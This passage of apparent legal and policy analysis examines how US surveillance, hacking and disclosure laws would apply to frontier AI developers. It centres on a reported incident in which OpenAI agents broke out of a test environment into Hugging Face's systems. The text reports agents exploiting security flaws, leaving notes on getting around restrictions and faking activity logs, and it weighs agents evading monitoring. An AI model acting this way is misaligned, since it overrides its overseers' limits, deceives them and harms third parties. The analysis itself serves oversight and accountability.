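A FISA order would have been much harder to get, because nothing pointed to a foreign power. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said people associate cyberattacks with nation states and hacker groups, not with a company like OpenAI. That may explain why someone would suspect a foreign government, but an attacker's skill is weak evidence that it works for one. Hugging Face itself reportedly suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026).

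The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the intrusion would have been an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. Even then, the intrusion might not have justified a FISA order. A private Chinese company is not a foreign power merely because it is Chinese, so the FBI would have had to connect the company or the attack to the Chinese government or another foreign power.

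All of this assumes that the victim calls the FBI promptly. Hugging Face took days to detect the attack, so there may have been little left to intercept by the time the FBI heard. Investigators could have asked Hugging Face for its logs and waited in case the intruder returned. In a separate set of break-ins by Anthropic's models, two of the three affected organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic investigated, so before then they could not have authorized anyone to monitor the intruder.

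When Hugging Face learned on July 20 that the agents were OpenAI's, it might have lost its power to invite the FBI to watch them, if they had still been active. OpenAI has published models on Hugging Face's site, so it presumably had an account and an agreement that gave it access to part of the system. If so, Hugging Face now knew that the intruder was a company with a contract, and OpenAI was arguably no longer a "computer trespasser". The government could reply that an ordinary user agreement does not cover the internal systems that the agents entered, but the words "all or part" in the statutory definition make that reply difficult.

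But investigators now knew to ask OpenAI. With its consent, they could have read its test logs and the agents' message board, and watched any agents that were still running. OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate, and it says it has deactivated the more capable of the models involved.

If OpenAI had refused, the government would have had limited options. FISA would not have applied, because no foreign power was involved. A criminal wiretap requires the suspected offender to be an "individual". Investigators could have described an unknown hacker before July 18, but after that they would have had to explain which human had committed the crime. A search warrant for the logs would have been easier to get because it does not require a suspect, but a judge would still have had to find that a crime had probably occurred.

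### Whether anyone committed a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (*18 USC § 1030*), the main federal hacking law, applies to "whoever" breaks into a computer with the required state of mind. That word covers companies as well as individuals but not, on any ordinary reading, software, so a prosecutor would have to charge OpenAI or someone who worked there.

Schneier asked why nobody had. He compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988, which he called another experiment that escaped the lab. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think prosecutors have a plausible case. They cite a provision that punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They argue that it could be reckless to switch off a powerful model's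 safeguards, tell it to exploit security flaws and leave it connected to the outside world.

This argument has a gap because the cited provision requires intentional access and applies recklessness only to the damage. The cited precedents don't fill that gap, since they involved deliberate acts. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who had deliberately released a program to spread to other people's computers but had not meant to cause damage. In a 2021 civil case, a court let car owners sue Porsche over a software update that the company sent intentionally but that caused unintended damage. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had tried to keep their agents inside a closed environment.

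*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, distinguishes cases by what the person running the agent wanted or could foresee. If someone tells an AI agent to hack a company, he is as guilty as if he had used any other tool. If he gives a capable agent vague instructions, the outcome may depend on whether he could have foreseen a break-in. If neither the developer nor the operator could reasonably have anticipated it, criminal intent is very hard to prove.

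OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that the Hugging Face breach was unforeseeable. Its technical report showed that it had missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler cites a Reuters report that during earlier testing one agent had left notes for future versions of itself on how to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

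Alston & Bird notes that courts can treat "willful blindness" as knowledge, but the Supreme Court has reserved that doctrine for people who believe something is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Overlooking warnings is usually just carelessness, which doesn't meet that standard. Prosecutors would need evidence that someone at OpenAI expected the agents to break into other companies' computers and deliberately avoided checking.

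OpenAI has so far defended itself by saying that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's technical report agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported. But a person who breaks into a computer out of curiosity can still be guilty of hacking, because guilt generally depends on whether he intended the access, not whether he meant harm. OpenAI's better defense is that no human appears to have intended the access.

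A prosecutor might try to rely on the agents' own aims. The agents concluded that Hugging Face probably had the answers, and they worked to get in. On O'Keefe et al.'s account, that looks a lot like an intention. Companies can be criminally liable for what their employees do on the job, so the prosecutor could argue that OpenAI is responsible for its AI agents in the same way. The Restatement's view that a program is only an instrument is an obstacle to that argument. That view helps OpenAI against a criminal charge, but it also makes OpenAI, rather than its software, the likely trespasser under the wiretap law.

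In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI agents. The order may make prosecutors more willing to test these theories, but it cannot remove the intent requirement. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and he and 14 other state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve its records.

Civil courts have already had to decide who is responsible for an AI agent's access to a website. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The trial judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction. At the end of July, the injunction was on hold while the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for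 the western states, considered Perplexity's appeal.

Alston & Bird considers the trial judge's decision instructive because she applied the ordinary rules on computer access and focused on Amazon's withdrawal of permission rather than on whether a human had directed each visit. The decision would not help much in a criminal case against OpenAI. Perplexity built Comet to enter user accounts such as those on Amazon and allegedly continued after Amazon objected, so its intent to gain access is much easier to prove than OpenAI's would be.

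The case could matter more for surveillance, because a company may be a computer trespasser on a website if its AI agent lacks authorization once the website's owner has told the company to stop. Amazon could then let the FBI intercept the agent's traffic without a judge's approval, as long as the traffic was relevant to a lawful FBI investigation. The customers have contracts with Amazon and would not be trespassers themselves, but their orders and account details would be in the messages the FBI read.

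## The case for a new surveillance power written by Congress

If officials become convinced that the Delaware company is hiding a model that could take down power grids, they will probably look for a way to watch the company even though FISA does not seem to allow it. The Attorney General could quietly decide that the model is a threat to the national security, or government lawyers could ask the FISA court to read a word such as "entity" more broadly. The argument for a new power is that Congress should settle the question openly instead. It could define the danger, require a judge to find evidence of it, and make the government report how often it used the power.

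The history of phone records supports this argument. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI demand business records for intelligence investigations, and Congress later required the records to be "relevant" to one. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, explains that from 2006 the government used FISA court orders under this provision to collect records of domestic calls in bulk. The statute was public, but few readers would have guessed that "relevant" records included those of millions of people with no link to terrorism. The public learned of the program in 2013 from Edward Snowden's leaks. In 2015 Congress required the government to name a particular person, account or other identifier.

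FISA court judges approved the phone records program, so supporters of a new power can't rely only on the argument that a judge would prevent abuse. Much of the protection would have to come from narrow wording in the law and from reports to Congress on how judges were interpreting it.

Another reason to legislate is that a model can become dangerous before anyone plans to misuse it, and so before there is a crime for the FBI to investigate. Congress could also wait too long. When other FISA powers expired in 2020, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warned that Congress's continued inaction was bound to have "a terrible cost".

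A limited search found no bill or scholar proposing a surveillance power aimed at AI developers or AI agents, though such a proposal may exist. The case for such a power therefore has to draw on arguments about terrorism and other dangers.

The politics currently favor opponents of a new power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would narrow surveillance, partly because AI makes it easy to analyze data in bulk. One provision would require a warrant to make a company hand over an American's chatbot conversations. Congress has not managed to renew Section 702, so it would probably be reluctant to create a new power over American companies.

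### Three dangers that Congress added to FISA

Congress has nevertheless adapted FISA to new dangers several times. In August 2001 the FBI detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with an expired visa, on an immigration charge. Agents suspected he was planning an attack with airliners and wanted a FISA order to search his laptop. The FBI concluded it lacked the evidence to link him to a foreign power, a term that includes terrorist groups, so it never applied for the order. Weeks later, hijackers carried out the September 11 attacks.

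Congress responded in 2004 with the "lone wolf" clause. It let a judge treat a noncitizen who was not a permanent resident as an agent of a foreign power if he engaged in international terrorism, even without evidence tying him to a group. Supporters said terrorist networks had become looser and some attackers had radicalized themselves. Critics replied that the FBI could have lawfully searched Moussaoui's laptop under the existing FISA or with an ordinary criminal warrant. Senator Russ Feingold feared that FISA would become a substitute for criminal law.

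The FBI seems never to have used the "lone wolf" clause. The Justice Department admitted in 2009 that it had not yet relied on the clause, and The New York Times reported in 2020 that no use had become public since. In *Why Is the Lone Wolf FISA Provision Never Used?*, Chesney (2015) asked how broadly the FISA court interprets acting for a group. If the court accepts a loose connection, investigators may never have needed the clause. Congress let it lapse on March 15, 2020, but it still applies to investigations that began, and offenses that occurred, before then.

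This history is a reason for caution in drafting an AI clause. The FBI thought the law had a gap, critics thought the FBI had misread the law, and the new power then went unused for more than 15 years. The power's expiry dates did have some value, because they made Congress return to the subject repeatedly and gave it a reason to ask whether anyone was using the power.

In 2008 Congress added the international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction to FISA's grounds for surveillance, again including foreigners who don't work for a foreign power. Liu notes that this clause has no expiry date. Congress was cautious about Americans, and even the clause on people who spread such weapons for a foreign power excludes US persons. An American who sold centrifuge parts to a foreign government could be targeted only under one of FISA's older descriptions, such as engaging in secret intelligence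 activity that breaks the law.

The one exception is that the law, read literally, could treat a Delaware company that sold nerve gas abroad as a foreign power even without a foreign government behind it, but only if nearly all the company's people were foreign.

The U.S. Congress most recently expanded the definition of foreign intelligence information in 2024, when the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* added the international production, distribution and financing of certain drugs. Representative Chrissy Houlahan, who proposed the change with Representative Dan Crenshaw, wanted to help intelligence agencies stop cartels from bringing fentanyl into the country. Unlike the entries on terrorism and sabotage, the drug entry does not mention a foreign power.

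But the change affects only what information the government may seek, not whom it may target. An American who ran a fentanyl lab on his own would still not be an agent of a foreign power. The same act restates that the government must show a foreign link to target a US person under FISA.

None of the three amendments removed the requirement of a foreign link for an American individual. Congress could follow them closely and still usefully extend the law on AI, by letting the FBI target a foreign hacker who stole model weights for himself, or by adding the international trade in stolen models to the definition of foreign intelligence information. Neither change would affect the Delaware company, whose managers and staff are all American.

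### The Justice Department's 2003 draft

The Bush administration considered going further in a confidential Justice Department draft, *Patriot Act II (draft)* (2003), which leaked to the press in February of that year. The draft would have made anyone engaged in international terrorism a "foreign power", including an American who belonged to no group. Nobody introduced it in Congress, and the lone wolf clause that Congress passed in 2004 excluded Americans.

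The draft also proposed looser rules for investigating terrorism inside the United States. It quoted the Supreme Court's suggestion in the Keith case that Congress might set separate standards for domestic security surveillance, and stated that it "accepts the Court's invitation". Wiretap orders in terrorism cases would have lasted 90 days instead of 30, and judges could not have required progress reports more than once every 30 days.

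An AI clause could be built either way, as a new category in FISA or as a separate domestic warrant.

### A new category in FISA

The following sentence is only an illustration of what Congress might add to FISA's definitions:

> "Foreign power" also means an entity that controls an artificial intelligence system capable of causing mass casualties or a prolonged failure of critical infrastructure, and that knowingly conceals this capability from the United States government.

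Much of what a new surveillance power would need already exists. The FISA court can protect secrets and appoint an outside adviser, and FISA already requires reports to Congress. The rest of the statute would also apply once the company counted as a foreign power. Information about its model could then be foreign intelligence information, and its email system would be a facility that a foreign power was using.

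But calling an American company a foreign power would have side effects. The U.S. Code treats a foreign power's foreign employees in the United States as its agents, so every engineer at the company on a temporary work visa would become a possible target, at home and at work, without having done anything wrong. An order against the company itself could last a year. Congress could avoid these results by creating a new term, such as "covered developer", and applying only the parts of FISA it wanted.

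Congress also couldn't settle the constitutional question by defining an American company as foreign, because the company would still be American. The FISA court's approval would meet the Keith ruling's requirement that a judge approve the surveillance, but the standard the judge applied would also have to be reasonable.

In 2002 the appeals court above the FISA court upheld FISA orders against a constitutional challenge. Edgar (2003), in *Interested Persons Memo*, an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that the court relied partly on two safeguards. The government had to show that a target was acting for a foreign power, and an American's activities had to at least possibly involve a crime. Edgar argued that the 2003 draft endangered FISA by weakening both. The illustrative AI clause has neither, so it is more exposed to this objection than the draft's terrorism clause,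 which at least required involvement in terrorism.

This problem is serious but perhaps not fatal. The 2002 court relied on the safeguards to find FISA reasonable, but a different law might be reasonable for other reasons. Congress could include a shorter time limit, a narrower definition or a higher standard of proof.

Sievert, in the *National Security Law Journal*, argues that Congress should instead relax the existing standard and let the government use FISA on reasonable suspicion, which is less than probable cause. He relies on the "special needs" doctrine, under which courts sometimes excuse the government from ordinary warrant rules when it has a purpose beyond normal law enforcement. According to Liu, the FISA appeals court applied the doctrine in 2008 to targets believed to be outside the United States. Sievert's argument gives little support for surveilling a purely domestic developer,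 the kind of organization that the Keith ruling protects.

### A domestic security warrant

Congress could instead put the power beside the criminal wiretap law and give it to ordinary federal judges. Again, the wording is only an illustration:

> A judge may approve interception for up to 30 days if there is probable cause to believe that an identified artificial intelligence system is likely to cause deaths or a prolonged failure of critical infrastructure, that the people responsible for it have deceived the government about it or cannot stop it, and that less intrusive methods would fail.

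This version wouldn't treat an American company as foreign. Congress could also keep the wiretap law's notice rule. The company, unlike most targets of FISA orders, would then eventually learn of the surveillance and could challenge it.

The worry is that a special warrant for domestic threats would expand in scope. Edgar objected to the 2003 draft partly because it would have allowed looser surveillance of "entirely domestic activity". He also warned that the draft's definition of terrorism could cover some protest tactics, such as those of anti-abortion activists. The draft relaxed the deadlines but still required a crime. The AI warrant would drop that requirement, so in that respect it would be a bigger step.

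### How the two drafts would work

The table applies the illustrative wording to three situations.

| Situation | New FISA category | Domestic security warrant |
|---|---|---|
| A developer silently hides a model that could take down power grids, but has no plan to use it | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A frontier developer criticizes the government and has hidden nothing dangerous | Not covered, unless a judge treats ordinary business secrecy as concealment | Not covered |
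| An AI agent is loose in a company's network, and the company does not know | Not covered | Covered only if the company cannot stop the agent and asking for its help would fail |

The developer in the first row, the Delaware company, fits the FISA category because its managers know what the model can do and are concealing it. But a judge would first have to decide what "capable" means. A model that finds flaws in power grid software can help a utility fix them or help an attacker exploit them. Whether it can cause a blackout depends on who is using it, what other tools they have and how well the utilities have protected themselves.

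The word "capability" in FISA's definition of weapons of mass destruction is of little use as a model for a new statute. It describes objects such as bombs and toxins, and possessing such an object is not enough to make someone a target.

The laws that courts strike down as too vague are usually ones that punish people, and a surveillance clause punishes nobody. Vagueness would still matter under the Fourth Amendment, because a judge can't sensibly find probable cause for something the law doesn't define. Congress could require an agreed government test instead of relying on the word alone. But the test would need frequent updating, and officials might not have access to a hidden model to test it.

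The word "conceals" could also lead some managers to test less or to avoid writing down what they find. A company that tests its models carefully and keeps the results private could become a target, while a company that never runs the tests has nothing to conceal. Extending the clause to dangers the company "should have known" about would reduce that incentive but make the clause vaguer.

The domestic warrant probably would not cover the Delaware company. Its managers have said nothing to the government, and silence is normally deception only when there is a duty to speak. They also have no plan to use the model, so the government would have to show that harm was likely for another reason, such as an imminent theft. So the version that is easier to defend in court leaves much of the original gap open.

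Neither draft should cover a company merely because it criticizes the government. But every frontier developer has powerful models and keeps some information about them confidential. Under the FISA category, a hostile official could describe that confidentiality as concealment and cite the company's own safety papers as evidence that its models were dangerous. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's hostility in the press suggests that this is plausible.

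FISA's existing protection for speech would help, but not enough, because it only bars a judge from relying "solely" on protected activities. Congress could require the judge to disregard protected speech and research and decide whether the remaining evidence justifies the order. The judge could still treat a company's statement that its model was safe as evidence that the company had lied, but could not count a paper on the dangers of AI or a speech against the President's policies in support of the order.

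Two features of the 2024 act would also be worth copying. It bars political appointees from taking part in approving the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans. It also generally requires the judge who issued a FISA order against an American to hear any request to extend it. Neither rule would stop an Attorney General from seeking an order against a critic, but a judge who had seen the first application could compare what the government predicted with what the surveillance found.

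The results are the opposite for the loose AI agent. The FISA category does not fit, because a company can't knowingly conceal something it doesn't know about. The domestic warrant could apply, since it requires evidence about an AI system rather than a suspect. But if the company is unaware of the agent, the FBI can usually tell it. Most companies would then shut the agent down or invite investigators in, and a judge should refuse the warrant because a less intrusive method was available. The power would matter mainly when a company denied the problem, or when telling its staff might also alert the agent.

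The Fourth Amendment also requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched "particularly", which is easy for a company's email server but hard for software that can copy itself to new machines. Courts have faced a similar problem with "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect who keeps changing phones. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld them under the criminal wiretap law in *United States v. Petti*. Liu explains that the court relied on the law's requirement that investigators identify the target and show that his actions suggested an intent to avoid surveillance.

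An AI agent that moved between servers to avoid monitoring might meet the second condition. Identifying the agent precisely would be harder, because thousands of copies of the same model may be doing legitimate work. A warrant could list the accounts and machines the agent was known to have used, rather than cover every server that ran the model. FISA once required the government to notify the court within 10 days when a roving wiretap moved to a new place, but prior approval for each new company would be safer for software that spreads within minutes.

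### Whether a dangerous capability is enough

Both drafts raise the question of whether the government can secretly watch an American company that has committed no crime. Supporters of a new power have some legal precedent. The Keith opinion cited a 1967 case in which the Supreme Court allowed housing inspectors to get a warrant for a building without evidence of a violation there, as long as the inspection program was reasonable. Supporters could argue that a model able to cause a regional blackout deserves at least as much scrutiny as a building that might have faulty wiring.

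The comparison works better for inspecting a model than for tapping a company's email, because an inspector arrives openly and looks for particular hazards, while a wiretap secretly records people talking about their pay, health and legal advice as well as their work. Congress has also been reluctant to go this far. Even the lone wolf clause, which never applied to Americans, required a person to be engaged in terrorism or preparing for it.

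Capability alone is therefore unlikely to justify a secret wiretap of an American company, although no court has considered the question. A warrant that also required evidence of deception or a loss of control would be easier to justify, because the government would have a specific reason to think an open request might fail.

Congress could also close much of the gap without creating a new kind of warrant. It could make it a crime to hide a dangerous model from the government and add that crime to the list of offenses for which the wiretap law allows wiretaps. The FBI could then seek an ordinary criminal wiretap against the Delaware company's managers, and the judge would look for evidence of an offense. Congress would first have to decide what developers must tell the government.

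## The case for disclosure laws instead of surveillance

A disclosure law would require every frontier developer to tell the government about its most dangerous models. It would apply to the Delaware company because of what the company builds, so the government wouldn't need to find a foreign link or a crime. The company would know what it had to report and could challenge the rule in open court.

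A disclosure law could also produce better information than a wiretap. If the FBI tapped the company's email, it would see only what the engineers wrote about their model and any test results they happened to send, and it could not run tests of its own. If the company had never tested whether its model could attack a power grid, the FBI would find no results, whereas a statute can require the company to run that test.

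Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but start building the ability to regulate, because competent institutions take a long time to create. Reporting duties and information-gathering powers would let officials learn early how to securely collect, analyze and share information about frontier systems. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible, which is plausible for a short incident report but less so for the audits and inspections that others have proposed.

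### What binds developers today

The main legal duties come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. California requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 notes that the law sets no particular standard for these plans. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks.

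All three states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how little the definition covers. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but it counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

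OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but doubted that the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a California emergency services official, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Researchers later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that they deceived OpenAI but does not settle whether the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

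OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, to the public and to the European Union's AI regulators. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* questions how far the European reporting duty extends.

No federal statute requires an AI developer to report a dangerous model. In January 2024 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to collect information privately from frontier developers. It later proposed a rule requiring regular reports but never finalized it.

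President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, invites developers to let the government examine new models before release. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes this voluntary arrangement as a 30-day early access program. The White House has also written a framework for overseeing the most powerful models but has kept the text secret. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), companies at an early August meeting about the framework were not allowed to photograph it. The final version of the framework had no process for public incident reporting.

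In September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Capitol Releases' *What They’re Saying* describes it as an updated version of the Commerce Department provisions in their broader draft, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. The Super Intelligence Force may also recommend a reporting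 duty.

### Incident reports

The proposals differ most on what a company must report. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, suggests an unusual definition of a reportable incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it.

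Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help an amateur attack critical infrastructure, then finds the model giving someone step-by-step help with an attack on an electrical substation. The claim now looks false, so the company must report the event, even if the attack never happens. A government agency could then warn the grid operator and coordinate the response.

Ortega borrows the idea of reporting near misses from other dangerous industries. In 2024, for example, the owner of a nuclear plant had to notify regulators that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Nuclear operators must report an incident within one to 24 hours, depending on its severity. Genetic engineering laboratories must report an escaped organism within 24 hours.

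Ortega admits that his definition rewards companies for claiming as little as possible. He suggests that the agency could review each national security case before release and insist on some broad claims. A larger gap is that his plan covers only publicly released models. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, so the plan would probably have missed it. Ortega notes that companies could also write these cases for models they use internally.

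The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would come closer to covering the break-in. Unlike the state laws, it counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's agents left an environment meant to contain them, which sounds like a loss of control. But the bill's definitions do not explain the phrase, and a company might argue that it never lost control because it could still shut its agents down.

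The table compares the main reporting rules.

| Law or proposal | What a developer must report | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mostly incidents that cause harm | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
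| FRONTIER Act | Also weight theft and loss of control without harm | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |
| Ortega's plan | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | A government agency | 24 hours | Not specified |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Critical incidents involving deployed models | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

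A single $1 million fine would do little to deter a company with billions in revenue. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty is a stronger deterrent, since a company that hid one incident for 100 days could owe up to $100 million.

The last row describes OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026. Khan (2026), in a critique of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that the hard part is defining what counts as an incident. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later the government still had not settled which attacks must be reported. Khan adds that developers cannot observe incidents involving a model after they publish its weights, so such reporting rules largely miss open models.

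OpenAI published its blueprint about six weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has since asked the state to extend SB 53 to conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it would not cover a model that was merely capable of causing a blackout.

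### Reports on internal models

A more useful rule for the Delaware company would require reports on dangerous models before anything goes wrong. Developers usually have better models internally than they sell to the public, and may run them with fewer safeguards. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Institute for Progress, 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues worry that these models will increasingly do AI research themselves. Capabilities could then improve quickly with little warning to anyone outside the company.

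California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would require similar confidential reports to the Commerce Department. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research, even if no accident has occurred.

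Fist and colleagues want developers to publish much more, including how much research they delegate to AI and how often humans check it. But they would make most of this disclosure voluntary, with legal mandates mainly for risk management, serious incidents and the written rules companies train their models to follow.

Arnold and Llerena point out that if developers only have to share the risk assessments they carry out, a developer could avoid reporting by skipping the assessments or doing them badly. They would therefore set minimum standards for the assessments. They also prefer reports on a regular schedule, because a company preparing to release a model has a reason to rush its tests.

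### Inspectors and auditors

The government learns from written reports only what the company chooses to include. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission placed at least two of its own inspectors at every nuclear plant. Federal inspectors can also make unannounced visits to laboratories that handle certain dangerous organisms, and can examine the laboratories' records.

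Fist and colleagues propose a milder version for AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would place staff inside frontier companies to learn about major research projects, internal models and how the companies handle risk. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. They do not say that companies would have to let CAISI staff in or would face a penalty for refusing.

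Ortega proposes making access compulsory after an incident. The agency could demand documents, test the model extensively and examine some of its internal workings. It could then order every relevant developer to fix the weakness it found. Ortega calls the power to demand access an "intelligence-gathering" authority, but a regulator would use it openly, and the company would know what it had handed over.

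OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She contrasts it with Anthropic's proposal, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. OpenAI's version might be enough for learning what a model can do, but it would not cover the Delaware company if the company never released its model.

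Audits are the least intrusive way to check a company's claims. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety plans (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Developers would publish the results with sensitive details removed and send them to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General. A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

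Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would have to retain a verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, that could access unredacted records at any time. If the organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A developer that violated a suspension order could owe up to $10 million per day.

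Khan doubts that enough qualified auditors exist, and notes that auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they examine pays them. She suggests that the government could assess frontier labs directly, since there are only about five. That would probably be faster than creating an auditing industry, though CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for the same scarce experts.

### Employees who report dangers

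An engineer at the Delaware company could reveal what its official reports left out. SB 53 protects employees who report to the state attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. But the law mainly protects employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who came across the model might not qualify.

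A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who report AI security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety. An employee fired for such a report could seek reinstatement and back pay. Senator Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and Congress has not passed it.

The FRONTIER Act does less for whistleblowers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk (2026), the bill would create a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents. Even if employees could use that channel, it might not cover a dangerous model that had not yet caused an incident.

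### Monitoring data centers

The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor the computing power used for AI without the owner's cooperation, which sounds like a call for surveillance. Fist and colleagues suggest using satellite images, intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales.

Fist and colleagues have foreign targets in mind. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous AI research, each would want to know whether the other had hidden data centers. Inside the United States, Fist and colleagues think the government could enforce such limits by threatening legal action. So their report does not support secretly monitoring an American company's data centers.

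They do want the FBI, the NSA and the CIA to work more closely with American developers against foreign spies. This would include monitoring software use and conducting physical surveillance to catch spies, and even AI agents, that try to steal secrets. The companies would be partners rather than targets. But an agency that helped monitor a company's network could learn a lot about the company's models.

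### What the Constitution allows

Reporting duties have the strongest constitutional basis. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made companies file reports with the Federal Trade Commission. The Court said an agency can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law, as long as it has authority over the subject and its demand is reasonably specific and relevant. A company also cannot refuse to report because it might incriminate itself, since the privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals.

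A law that requires developers to publish information is easier to challenge than one that requires them to report it privately. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies disclose how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it probably compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. A developer might make a similar argument against a rule requiring it to publish its opinions about catastrophic risk. The argument would be weaker against a rule requiring it to report confidentially when its AI agents broke into another company's servers.

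Under the Fourth Amendment, the government usually needs a warrant to inspect a business that refuses entry. As with housing inspections, the warrant can rest on a neutral plan rather than on suspicion. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), after the owner of an electrical and plumbing business turned away a workplace safety inspector.

The government can inspect without a warrant in a "closely regulated" industry. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a junkyard, the Court set three conditions:

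- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law must do the job of a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

The Court has kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. When it refused to apply the exception to hotels in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it noted that it had recognized only four industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Frontier AI has almost no history of close regulation, which counts against adding it to the list. But the Court also observed that running a hotel does not pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and the government could argue that developing a model that can take down power grids does pose such a risk. No court is known to have decided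 whether the exception covers frontier AI.

Even if the exception does not apply, Congress could satisfy *Patel* by letting a company object to a neutral official before handing over its records. For surprise visits, a judge could approve an inspection plan without telling the company in advance. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act might need similar rules, because a private body that searches on the government's orders can count as part of the government.

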